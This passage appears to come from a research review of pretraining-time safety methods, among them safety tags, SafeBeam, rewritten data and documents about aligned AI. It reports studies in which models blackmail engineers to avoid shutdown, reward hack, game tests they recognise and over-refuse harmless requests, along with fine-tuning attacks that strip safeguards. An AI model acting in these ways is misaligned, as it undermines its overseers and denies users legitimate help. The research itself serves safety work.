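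The researchers then had another language model search for prompts that made the models behave badly. After ten rounds, conditional training still did up to ten times better than ordinary training on toxicity and personal data, but every model was still getting worse when the search ended. Using the labels throughout pretraining also worked better than adding them later. The score for leaked personal data was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels in the last half of training and 0.0023 with labels in the last tenth.

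These scores come from the same software that labelled the training data. If that software mislabelled harmless slang as abuse, a model that learned the same error would get a better score.

### Why a label keeps knowledge that a filter removes

The model still learns to predict every word of a sentence labeled as bad, because the sentence adds log p(xⁱ | cⁱ, all earlier text) to the training objective, whereas a dropped document adds nothing. The label only affects when the model is likely to produce such a sentence.

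Suppose one in ten sentences about port inspectors in the training data is an insult. A model trained without labels will insult inspectors in about one in ten of the sentences it writes about them. A model trained with accurate labels learns to insult them almost never after the good label and almost always after the bad one. Both kinds of sentence train the same weights, so the model can use facts from bad text when it writes after the good label. For example, it might learn from the veltrine recipe that the gas lingers in closed holds, and later warn a sailor about it.

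That is an advantage if the model should recognise abuse, and a serious drawback if it should not know the recipe.

### Instructions in ordinary words

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, marked toxicity with readable text instead of special labels. They scored 2,000-token passages with the Perspective API. In one version, they put "toxicity: 0.5" in front of most toxic passages and "toxicity: 0.1" in front of half of the clearly harmless ones. In another, they used sentences such as "This is a non-toxic post." About 65% of the passages in the second version had no instruction, so the model also learned from ordinary text.

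The researchers counted how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic. With an instruction to be non-toxic in front of the prompt, this rate was 61% lower than for an ordinary model, averaged over four models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Replacing the most toxic 4% of training passages with harmless ones lowered it by only 17%. With 8.3 billion weights, the reductions were 69.5% and 19.6%. Scores on ordinary language tasks stayed about the same.

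Most of the benefit depended on the instruction in the prompt. Without it, the reduction was 54 percentage points smaller. Since the team gave the instruction only to models trained with such instructions, the experiment doesn't show how much it would have helped a model trained without them. Prabhumoye and colleagues also acknowledge that a user can use the opposite instruction to ask for toxic text.

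Exact scores, such as 0.67, worked less well than the two fixed numbers. In the smallest setup, the fixed numbers reduced the rate of toxic continuations by 36%, while exact scores reduced it by only 7%. The model probably learned two common labels more easily than many rare ones.

### One page through Safety Pretraining

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combined labels with rewritten and newly written text to produce SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights. SafeLM was trained on educational web pages, mathematics, programming questions and synthetic textbooks. The project's classifier scored 600 billion tokens. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) implies that the released model trained on about a trillion tokens.

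Every page first gets a safety score from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of pages, which the team used to train a small classifier. Qwen 2.5-7B, an open-weight model, also scored pages, and the team kept the higher of the two scores. Mild swearing gets a 1, a brief mention of politics or religion a 2, and a stereotype or moderate violence a 3. Slurs and strong profanity aimed at people get a 4, and instructions for harmful acts a 5. The worst passage determines the page's score, so the fumigator's memoir gets a 5 even though 800 of its 1,000 tokens are harmless.

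Llama 3.1 8B takes pages that score from 1 to 3 and rewrites them for schoolchildren in a randomly chosen style, such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a conversation between parent and child. It has to keep the ideas, explain why any of them are sensitive and make every sentence safe to read on its own. Suppose a newspaper printed the memoir without the recipe and the insults, but kept a line about a captain who murdered a rival with veltrine. This version might score 3. In the rewrite, a child might ask what happened to the captain's rival, and a parent might explain that some people misused a gas meant for rats. The resulting dataset, SafeWeb, contains 100 billion tokens.

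Pages that score 4 or 5 become refusals. The full memoir might become a dialogue in which a user asks how to make veltrine, and the assistant politely declines, explains that the gas kills people and suggests a course in safe fumigation. For variety, the software often replaces "User" and "Assistant" with names or occupations, such as a student and a teacher. The team called this dataset RefuseWeb.

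Llama then turns the dialogue into an article like those on educational websites, perhaps about why fumigators should not share dangerous recipes. These articles form the Moral Education dataset. They present the reasons for a refusal without the conversation around it, so that the model might apply those reasons more widely.

The original memoir, including the recipe, also goes into the training data, with a special tag that marks it as potentially unsafe. The software inserts the tag at random positions throughout the text. The number of tags is 5% of the text's length, or about 50 for the memoir. Safe pages never contain the tag.

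### How the tags steer the output

The developer can use the tag to avoid harmful output with a method called SafeBeam. It builds on beam search, which develops several possible continuations at once and keeps the most probable. For each candidate, SafeBeam also computes the model's probability that the next token is the tag. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probability, then keeps the most probable of the rest.

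Suppose a model is completing "The crew cleared the hold by" and considers four next words.

| Next word | Probability of the word | Probability that the tag follows |
|---|---|---|
| mixing | 0.40 | 0.030 |
| pouring | 0.25 | 0.020 |
| opening | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| calling | 0.15 | 0.001 |

Ordinary decoding would favour "mixing", which probably leads to the recipe. SafeBeam discards "mixing" and "pouring" and favours "opening", as in opening the hatches. Even in harmful text, the tag appears at only about one position in 20, so tag probabilities should rarely go far above 0.05. SafeBeam therefore relies on comparing candidates, which is also a weakness because it keeps half of them even when all are harmful and discards half even when all are harmless.

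### What each addition contributed

Maini and colleagues post-trained all their models on data that included examples of refusals, after which every model refused nearly all harmful requests on four standard tests. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems and repeated the tests. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a safeguard, so the second round of tests can show whether safe behaviour depends only on post-training. The capability column gives the average score on nine benchmarks.

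| Pretraining data | Attack success after mathematics training | Average capability |
|---|---|---|
| All pages, unchanged | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| With rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% | not reported |
| With Moral Education as well | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| With tags and SafeBeam as well | 8.4% | not reported |

Compared with the row above, rewriting lowered attack success by 10.2 points, refusals by 8.5, Moral Education by 5.1, and tags with SafeBeam by 11.6. The paper's figures don't support its claim that Moral Education brought the largest gain. The team added the material in only one order, and Moral Education might have contributed more if it had come before the refusals, since the two datasets teach similar lessons.

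The tags had to be in the pretraining data to work well. When they were introduced only in post-training, attack success after the mathematics training was about 30%. Even before any post-training, safety material reduced the share of harmful prompts that the base model completed from 44% to 11%.

The average capability score obscures changes on individual tests. Adding all the rewritten pages, refusals and articles lowered scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, from 35.2% to 33.3%, and on mathematics from 7.0% to 4.7%. It raised the score on Winogrande, a test of common sense, from 57.5% to 60.6%. MMLU scores were between 27% and 29%, too close to random guessing to be very informative. The results are good evidence against a large general loss in a small model, but only weakly indicate the effect on specialised knowledge.

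### Why the cleanest data gave a less robust model

Training only on pages that scored 0 made the model less robust than training on everything. Maini and colleagues suggest that it hadn't learned how to respond to harmful text because it had never seen any. This fits the earlier finding that models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising abuse. But the difference was only five points, which could partly be chance. The filter was also extreme, removing pages for even a mild swear word or a mention of religion. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effects of a narrow filter for weapons knowledge, like the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

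*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, tested a safe-only model again. With ordinary decoding, a base model trained only on safe pages was less safe than models that also received rewritten pages and refusals. Adding safety material therefore worked better than filtering alone, but the follow-up had no model trained on unchanged data, so it doesn't show whether filtering alone was worse than doing nothing.

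Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, found another reason why safe data can produce an unsafe model. They invented a small medical world of drugs and their effects, and trained models with 135 million weights on descriptions of it. They classed sentences such as "drug B leads to heart failure" as safe, because patients need to know about side effects, and the reverse, that heart failure can be caused by drug B, as harmful, because it answers someone who wants to cause heart failure.

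The researchers removed all the reverse statements about harmful effects and trained the model to refuse such requests. When they wrote the start of its answer, the model still gave harmful answers 30.6% of the time, so it had worked out the reverse from the safe statements. After harmless fine-tuning, the rate was 43.2%. Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings led to higher rates in the same two tests, 43.0% and 62.0%, presumably because a warning that drug B can cause heart failure still names the drug. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%.

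These were simple rewrites in an artificial world, and the rewriting in Safety Pretraining also removes details. But the experiment shows that the two aims of rewriting conflict, because the more useful information a rewritten page keeps, the more a model can use to reconstruct the harmful part.

### What happens under stronger attacks

Fine-tuning on mathematics problems is a mild test, because the problems aren't chosen to break the model's safeguards. Li, Tang and colleagues also fine-tuned SafeLM on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose above 75%, about as high as for an ordinary model, and stayed above 60% with SafeBeam. SafeLM was also vulnerable to attacks that only changed the prompt or wrote the start of its answer.

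They blame the random placement of the tags, which may appear before the harmful words they are meant to mark. A tag in the middle of the memoir's story about weevils gives the model little information about which part is dangerous. Their method adds a label after every passage of about 100 words. The text continues if the label is "Safe" and ends if it is "Unsafe", in which case the type of harm is also given. They use the same format in post-training, so that the model checks its own answer as it writes.

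After the harmful fine-tuning, attacks succeeded only 7% of the time on a model with 1.7 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. The model also identified 91% of harmful answers when verdicts were used in both pretraining and post-training, compared with 80% when they were used only in post-training.

The 7% figure assumes that the developer controls the fine-tuning, because the team mixed a few safety examples into the attacker's data and made each answer begin with a verdict. Attack success was 79.5% without these two measures, which a developer cannot enforce on open weights. Even harmless fine-tuning without them raised attack success from zero to 20.75%. None of these methods is therefore a strong defence against someone who has the weights and wants to undo its effects.

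### What the added text costs

Scoring and rewriting can take as much computation as training a small model. Using the same estimates as for filters, training a model with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens takes about 6.1 × 10²¹ operations. Writing 100 billion tokens with Llama 3.1 8B takes about 1.6 × 10²¹, or 26% as much, not counting the computation needed to read the original pages. If Qwen 2.5-7B scored all 600 billion tokens, scoring took another 8.4 × 10²¹ operations, more than training did.

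These shares would be much smaller for a large model. For a model with 70 billion weights, using the same proportion of rewritten text and the same helper models, writing would take about 0.6% of the training computation and scoring 3.3%.

The scoring models that the team tried and rejected made some strange mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B gave a text about a student's robotic sunglasses a 4 for suggesting self-harm and radiation exposure, and a smaller Qwen model gave a page of Christmas worksheets a 3 for illegal activity. The final system takes the higher of two scores, which catches more harmful pages but also sends more harmless ones for rewriting.

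Rewriting can lose facts and introduce errors. In one published example, a museum-style caption about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation between parent and child. Its opening omits the date and place and describes people hanging from trees, which the caption doesn't mention. Early prompts sanitised the text so much that it often left out important details. The final prompts preserved more, but all the published ones address schoolchildren or their teachers. Since a brief mention of politics or religion is enough for a score of 2, a lot of ordinary adult writing could be rewritten as gentle lessons.

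A single small model also generated all the new text, so its mistakes, overused phrases and criteria for refusal can recur across billions of tokens. The Gemini experiments suggest that such text may also pass unintended traits to models trained on it.

A model trained on many refusals may also refuse harmless requests. Maini and colleagues mention a modest increase in such refusals in their introduction, but found no increase on 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful. Minder and colleagues tested SafeLM on other harmless prompts in August 2026, and it refused 33.2% of them. Their own small models, trained on documents with comments written from an assistant's point of view, refused between 13.6% and 17.2%.

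The pretraining data may not be the main reason SafeLM refuses harmless prompts. When Minder and colleagues applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, it refused only 17.3% of the harmless prompts, but attacks on it succeeded more often. Some of SafeLM's apparent robustness may therefore have come from a general tendency to refuse.

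## Does what a model reads about AI change how it behaves?

The web contains a lot of writing about AI, including novels in which machines turn on their makers and research papers on how a model might deceive its developers. In the first controlled experiment on how such text affects pretraining, a model trained with this writing left in chose the harmful option in 45% of test scenarios. The figure fell to 31% when the researchers removed most writing about AI, and to 9% when they instead added documents about AI systems that behave well. The experiment is much stronger evidence that adding such documents helps than that stories of treacherous AI make models treacherous, which was the worry that prompted it.

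### Self-fulfilling misalignment

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025) that writing about misalignment could help cause it. A model trained on a blog post predicting that advanced AI will have bad goals may become more likely to develop such goals.

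Turner suspected that the same text could also make a model better at evading security and monitoring. That problem would come from what the model knows rather than how it is inclined to behave, so it may need a different remedy.

The post called for a dataset to measure the effect in existing models, then a small-scale comparison of remedies, then a large trial at an AI company. Each step would depend on positive results from the one before. Turner told Transformer, in *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

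### How a model might pick up a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic describe a possible mechanism in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). To predict the next line of a novel or a forum thread, a model has to predict what each person in it would say. Pretraining therefore teaches it to simulate many characters, or personas. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant that answers users. Each example of a good reply makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it.

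The model learns early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI, so it draws on the AI characters in its pretraining data. Many of these are bad role models, such as the Terminator or HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

A strict version of this account treats post-training as an update of probabilities. If k is a kind of character, x a prompt and y the reply in a training example, then

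P(k | x, y) ∝ P(k) · P(y | x, k)

P(k) is the probability the model assigns to character k before it sees the example. Suppose that after pretraining, the odds are 4 to 1 that a port's AI assistant is honest rather than treacherous. Thousands of polite answers about tide tables don't change these odds, because either character would give them. But if an example shows the assistant reporting its own mistake, which an honest assistant would do 90% of the time and a treacherous one 30%, the odds rise to 12 to 1. On this account, what a model read in pretraining matters most in situations that post-training did not cover. Marks and colleagues think the strict version of this account is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

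Some odd experimental results fit the looser version well. After researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models also produced text expressing a desire to harm people, a result called emergent misalignment. The effect disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code, presumably because writing it on request does not suggest a malicious character. Descriptions alone can also change behavior. A model trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German did so when told to act as Pangolin, although it had seen no demonstrations.

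Hu and colleagues ran an experiment with descriptions closer to those Turner worries about. They trained models on plain statements that Claude often "reward hacks", meaning it exploits flaws in how its work is scored. *Consider keeping your threat models private* reports that the models' written reasoning shifted markedly towards seeking reward, but adds that such reasoning is less obviously dangerous than actual cheating.

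Marks and colleagues also wrote the beginning of a private thought for Claude Opus 4, about not revealing its secret goal, and let the model finish it. The model wrote that its goal was to make paperclips, a standard example in stories of AI takeover. Nothing in post-training would plausibly have rewarded that goal, so it must have come from pretraining text. But the researchers had already told the model that it had a secret, so the result doesn't show that it actually had this goal.

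Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. In one test, a user's message described a coin toss between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and a harmful one, and stopped just before the result. The model completed the user's sentence with the outcome leading to the preferred task 88% of the time, and with the other outcome 1% of the time. The base model typically gave both about equal probability, so post-training had changed the model's predictions even where the Assistant was not speaking. Marks and colleagues also expect that much longer post-training could teach a model goal-directed behaviour that depends little on any character. Stories in the pretraining data would then matter less.

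### The Alignment Pretraining experiment

Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues tested the hypothesis in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The unfiltered version started from the comparison model in *Deep Ignorance*. For the second version, the team used blocklists to remove general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent machines or other non-human beings, then repeated some of the remaining documents to replace the lost tokens.

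The last two versions used the unfiltered data plus extra documents, which made up about 1% of the total. Language models wrote these documents as news articles, research papers, lectures, science fiction and film summaries. One set shows an AI in a difficult situation taking the wrong action, and the other shows it taking the right one, with an explanation of why it rejected the alternative.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it questions, each describing a scenario with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the model's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all 4,174 questions from articles, podcasts and textbooks about AI safety. The extra documents covered situations like those in the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources,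 with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The team wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which were based on textbooks, to test whether the effects would carry over to them. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
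| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing text about AI. A fifth version, which combined the two, performed about as well as the one with good examples alone. This fits the earlier argument that teaching a model values requires describing them, which deleting text can't do. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had read very little about AIs facing high-stakes decisions, whereas the added documents often showed an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it.

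The evidence that bad examples do harm is less consistent. Training on billions of tokens about misaligned AI raised the rate of misaligned choices by only six points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook ones. With two options, a model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time. The 51% may therefore reflect a lack of preference more than a preference for misaligned actions, although strong preferences in both directions could also average out to about 50%. The filter's larger effect is hard to attribute to removing stories about bad AI, because the filter also removed neutral and favourable writing about AI.

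### What remained after post-training, and what it cost

All four models went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI.

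The model trained with added documents about misbehaving AI ended up less misaligned than the model trained on unfiltered data. A simple version of Turner's hypothesis predicts the opposite. However, adding such documents only near the end of training caused a lasting increase in misalignment. Tice and colleagues compare the first result to the 4chan experiment of Li and colleagues, in which early exposure to toxic text made toxicity easier to suppress afterwards.

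Post-training might also have closed more of the gap if its safety examples had covered deception and seeking power, the subjects of the test questions. Instead, the examples mostly concerned toxic language and dangerous requests. This mismatch may be why the best model's misalignment rose slightly during post-training.

The added documents about aligned AI lowered the post-trained model's average score on seven capability tests from 49% to 45%. Filtering lowered it to 48%. The paper describes the cost of adding documents as minimal, but the average includes some large losses:

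| Test | Unfiltered | Aligned documents added throughout |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 53% | 51% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 85% | 74% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35% | 30% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 66% | 55% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62% | 62% |

PIQA questions have two possible answers, so the model lost about two-thirds of its margin over random guessing. The cause is unclear. The documents were added to the ordinary training data without replacing any of it. Tice and colleagues point out that the makers of the web dataset had tuned it for several of these tests, so almost any addition might lower the scores. They also say that changing the order of the data may have mattered. Each run took about 20,000 H100 hours, which was too much for the team to do repeat runs and measure how much scores vary by chance.

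### Constitution documents and stories for Claude

Anthropic has tried a similar method on much more capable models. In 2025 it found that Claude 4 models, like those of other companies, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced this mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations with users. When the models instead had to read emails and use software tools, they seem to have fallen back on how AIs behave in pretraining text. In one such scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude, as if the safety training were tied to the Claude character.

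The researchers changed those expectations by taking base models that had already finished pretraining and training them further on a comparatively tiny set of documents that resemble pretraining text. They then used a small set of ordinary chats to turn the models into assistants.

Training only on stories, 14 million tokens of fiction about AI characters who follow Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), significantly reduced misaligned behaviour. Training on a larger set that combined such stories with documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misaligned behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. These stories described the character's reasoning and emotions, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations.

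None of the stories targeted blackmail, so the improvement carried over from quite different material. The team also put four versions of a small Claude model through reinforcement learning, and those trained on constitution documents kept their advantage.

Training directly on scenarios like the tests gave less general results. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptation lowered the average rate of misaligned behaviour from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on such scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in broader automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

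The best results came from conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Three million tokens of these worked as well as about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model also did better in the broader audit. The conversations were chats, not pretraining text, but they support the same idea that explaining good behaviour carries over better than giving examples of it. When the team skipped having Claude revise each answer to fit the constitution, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

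Training on documents taught models the constitution itself better than training on chats containing the same information. Kutasov and colleagues think this is because a model learns most of its facts from documents in pretraining, and learns from chats mainly how to use those facts.

A blackmail rate of 19% is still high. The experiment with 14 million tokens of stories compared them only with no stories, and a control group trained on neutral fiction would show how much the good behaviour in the stories contributed. The researchers don't know whether the psychological detail matters or whether any stories about kind AI characters would work. They also don't expect the method to stop a model from learning to cheat if reinforcement learning rewards cheating.

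### Does the model adopt good behaviour or only describe it?

A model could learn from such documents that people expect AI to behave well, and repeat this when asked, without acting on it. The results of Tice and colleagues do not rule this out, because their models only chose between two written actions, and the added documents described the same kinds of situation as the article questions. The textbook questions are a useful check, but they had the same format, came from the same field, and were also written by Claude Opus 4.5. The models were too small to carry out long tasks with tools, so the team could not observe how they would behave in such tasks.

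Kutasov and colleagues have better evidence because their models could take actions in the scenarios. They also found that models which recalled more of the constitution blackmailed less often, and took this as a sign that the models had partly internalised it. The correlation is not strong evidence, because models trained on more documents would probably improve on both measures even if recall and behaviour were unrelated. Another of their results is evidence against internalisation. After the training, models gave different answers to questions about what Claude thinks and about what "you" think, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

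Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, makes a broader version of the objection in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)* (2026). Writing after OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, he argues that the part of a model that converses with users does not seem to control the part that writes code. He compares the conversing part to the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who probably believed his own assurances of peace and learned of the invasion only hours before it began. If he is right, training on documents about an honest AI might improve the part that converses and leave the part that writes code unchanged. The argument rests on Yudkowsky's observations of two models, but it is a good reason to judge these methods by how a model behaves in long tasks with tools and not by what it says it would do.

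Another possibility is that the model recognises a test. In *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 30 to 49 billion weights on about 106 million tokens describing typical features of safety tests, such as ethical dilemmas, conflicting goals and unusual access to private information. In a set of scenarios that includes blackmail, the rate of harmful actions fell from 39.7% to 2.8% for Nvidia's Nemotron and from 37.0% to 8.8% for Qwen3. Most of the safety gains remained when the researchers counted only responses in which the model did not mention being tested.

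These reductions (about 93% and 76%) are proportionally larger than the 71% reduction from the constitution documents and stories, but smaller in percentage points. They came from training on text meant to describe tests, not to teach values, so some of the benefit of adding documents about AI in moral dilemmas could come from teaching models what a test looks like. The evidence is mixed. A third model, GLM 4.7 Flash, improved just as much in these scenarios after training on random web pages. Deckenbach and colleagues also used a benchmark with hypothetical and realistic requests. Nemotron's refusal rate rose by 8.5 points on the hypothetical requests and only 0.5 on the realistic ones, as one would expect if it were responding to signs of a test. Qwen3's rose by 15 points on both, which looks more like a general increase in caution.

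In an additional experiment, Tice and colleagues found that pretraining models on examples of well-behaved AI did not prevent emergent misalignment when they later trained the models on narrowly harmful data.

### Should models know how developers test them?

In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train and evaluate them* (November 2026), Tice proposed a different use of filtering. Developers of potentially dangerous models would remove details of specific training environments, tests and oversight mechanisms from the pretraining data. The aim is to withhold knowledge that a misaligned model could use, not to improve the model's character.

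Tice is concerned about "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it is being trained or tested and adjusts its behaviour to suit. The evaluation group Apollo reported that GLM-5.3 sometimes considered, without prompting, how its actions might affect its future behaviour through training. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 reasoned in detail about how a particular reinforcement learning method strengthens some behaviours over others. A model that understood these processes could behave well only when it mattered for its training. This would be harder for a model that lacked the details, so tests would be more likely to catch a fault.

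Tice acknowledges that the argument relies heavily on intuition and conceptual reasoning, and wants more experiments before making formal recommendations. Geodesic, the research group where Tice works, is running some. Deckenbach and colleagues also recommend removing documents about test methods, but they did not train a model on data with those documents removed. If their explanation is right, such a model should do worse on safety tests, and its developer would have to accept that the lower score is more accurate.

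Before the recent evidence appeared, *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) argued that developers should filter out more than just documents containing canary strings, because a very capable AI might otherwise predict the measures against it. Canary strings are unique codes that authors put in documents so that developers can find and exclude them.

The 2023 article also discussed the main drawback of filtering. Many developers want AI to help with safety research, and a model that has never read any would be less useful for it. It would also give poor advice to a government official who asked about the risks of AI. The article accepted the first point but argued that it applies only to plans that rely on AI to do safety research, and that the loss can be reduced. For example, a developer could test a filtered model first and then train a separate copy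 on the missing research, or keep that knowledge in removable weights, as GRAM does for virology.

A narrow filter would reduce capability less than the broad one in *Alignment Pretraining*. The details of a particular monitoring system probably appear in few documents, like the precise biological facts that filters have removed successfully. General knowledge of what tests look like is much more widespread, and this kind of knowledge changed behaviour in the experiments of Deckenbach and colleagues. A model with a search tool could also look up the missing details, and a strong one might infer from an implausible scenario that it is being tested.

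Writers could instead keep such material off the web, or stop writing about treacherous AI altogether. A reader of Turner's post doubted that self-censorship would make any difference among trillions of tokens. The results of Tice and colleagues support this doubt for stories about bad AI, since adding more than five billion tokens of them had only a small effect. There is a stronger case for keeping the details of a test secret, because a single document can be enough to reveal them.

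## Does it matter when safety material enters training?

The best time to add safety material to pretraining depends on its purpose. In the most carefully matched experiment so far, adding comments about values throughout pretraining changed a model's choices in moral dilemmas, but adding the same comments only at the end did not. Adding them at the end was enough, however, to help the model resist jailbreaks.

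A developer can add safety material to a nearly finished model and go back to the saved version if it fails, whereas testing material added early takes a whole pretraining run. Earlier results on timing were mixed. Korbak and colleagues got better results from labels used throughout pretraining than from labels added later. But in experiments by Tice and colleagues, documents about misbehaving AI caused a lasting increase in misalignment when they were added only near the end.

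### Four starting points

Sam and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens and varied when they introduced the material from *Safety Pretraining*. One model received it from the start. Two others trained only on safe pages at first, then received the rewritten pages and refusals after 20% or 60% of the tokens. A fourth trained only on safe pages throughout. The team ran the comparison with and without the tags that mark harmful text. All the models then received the same post-training, followed by harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics.

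The table shows which start gave the safest model. SafeBeam is the decoding method that discards continuations likely to lead to the harmful-text tag.

| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics training | 20% | 0% |
| Attack strings optimised by software | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

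Sam and colleagues conclude that adding safety material earlier is generally better, with the clearest benefits after the mathematics training, though no starting point did best on every test. They suggest that SafeBeam depends on a reliable link between the tag and harmful text, which a model learns better with more practice. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activations also separated safe from harmful text most accurately when tagged data had been present from the start. With ordinary decoding, a model may benefit from learning how language works before safety material is added. The team did not test these explanations.

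Introducing safety material early did not make the models noticeably less useful. With ordinary decoding, they complied slightly more often with harmless requests and scored slightly better on benchmarks on average. With SafeBeam, they refused somewhat more harmless requests, but more of the answers they gave were helpful.

The experiment can't fully separate timing from quantity, because a model that first sees safety material 60% of the way through training sees much less of it than one that sees it from the start. Sam and colleagues reply that more material did not consistently make the models safer. This is evidence that quantity isn't the whole explanation, but the pattern could also come from two opposing effects or from chance. The error bands on attack success only reflect variation across repeated samples of answers, not across repeated pretraining runs.

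### Specialised subjects and the size of the dataset

Research on specialised subjects shows the effect of timing more clearly, because loss on chemistry or music is easier to measure than safety. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 billion weights on 200 billion tokens. In some runs, between 0.1% and 5% of these tokens came from a collection of chemistry, musical notation or mathematical proofs. Every model then trained on that collection alone until its loss on held-out text stopped falling.

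Each collection had only about 300 million tokens, so the early models read it many times. If a share δ of T pretraining tokens comes from a collection of D tokens, the number of passes is

E = Tδ / D

At 5%, the early model saw the collection about 33 times (200 billion × 0.05 / 300 million). Despite this repetition, it overfitted less during fine-tuning than a model seeing the collection for the first time, probably because the general text around the collection discouraged memorisation.

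Early exposure lowered the final loss by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. The early music model matched the ordinary model's best result with 57% as many pretraining tokens. Early models also forgot less general knowledge during fine-tuning. In the music experiments, which varied model size, the advantage increased with size up to the largest model tested, at 3 billion weights. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning data, a technique called replay, helped the ordinary music model, but it remained well behind the early one.

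Small collections were an exception. With 30 million tokens of music, long pretraining repeated the data too often, and the model did better when the music was added in the last tenth of pretraining. Carefully written safety material is also scarce. Anthropic's 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI characters would fall in this range, so a developer wanting to use them from the start might first have to generate many more stories.

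In these experiments, the models given the specialised text early still saw it more often in total. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, removed that advantage by training each small model on a music collection exactly once, varying how much of it came in pretraining and how much in post-training. Models that saw more of the music in pretraining were worse at music right after post-training, but retained more after later fine-tuning on chemistry. The researchers conclude that developers should divide such data between the two stages.

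In another of their experiments, post-training continued until the model stopped improving. Early exposure then made almost no difference to results immediately after post-training, and its benefit appeared only after the chemistry training. A safety test run straight after post-training could miss such a benefit. However, neither study measured safety, and a tendency to refuse may not persist the way knowledge of musical notation does.

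### Comments in the assistant's voice

Minder and colleagues applied the idea of early exposure to values in a method called Synthetic Persona Pretraining. They include the future assistant in the pretraining data as a character who comments on the documents. If post-training works by selecting a character learned in pretraining, it can then select this one instead of assembling an assistant from the characters found in web text.

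The team started with 500 billion tokens from the pretraining data of Olmo 3. They used SafeLM's classifier to find every document with a harm score of 3 or more, and added a random sample of milder documents with the same number of tokens. The two sets contained 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the total. For each document, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote a short first-person reflection, guided by a constitution with 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, dignity and power.

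A reflection appears at a random point in the document, after a special marker. It comments only on the text before it and cites any relevant articles of the constitution. In the fumigator's memoir, a reflection just after the veltrine recipe might read, "I would not pass this on. The gas kills people as easily as it kills rats [2.5]." Article 2.5 concerns dangerous capabilities. The model learns to predict both the memoir and the reflection, but it cannot use the reflection to predict the rest of the memoir, so the reflection does not interfere with what it learns from the original text.

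The reflections average 53 tokens and add only 0.55% to the training data, but writing them took about 13,000 hours of chip time. That is about twice the 6,300 hours needed to pretrain a model with 3 billion weights on all the data. For a model with 70 billion weights and the same data, writing the reflections would take about 9% as much chip time as pretraining, assuming that training time grows in proportion to model size.

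### Five matched models

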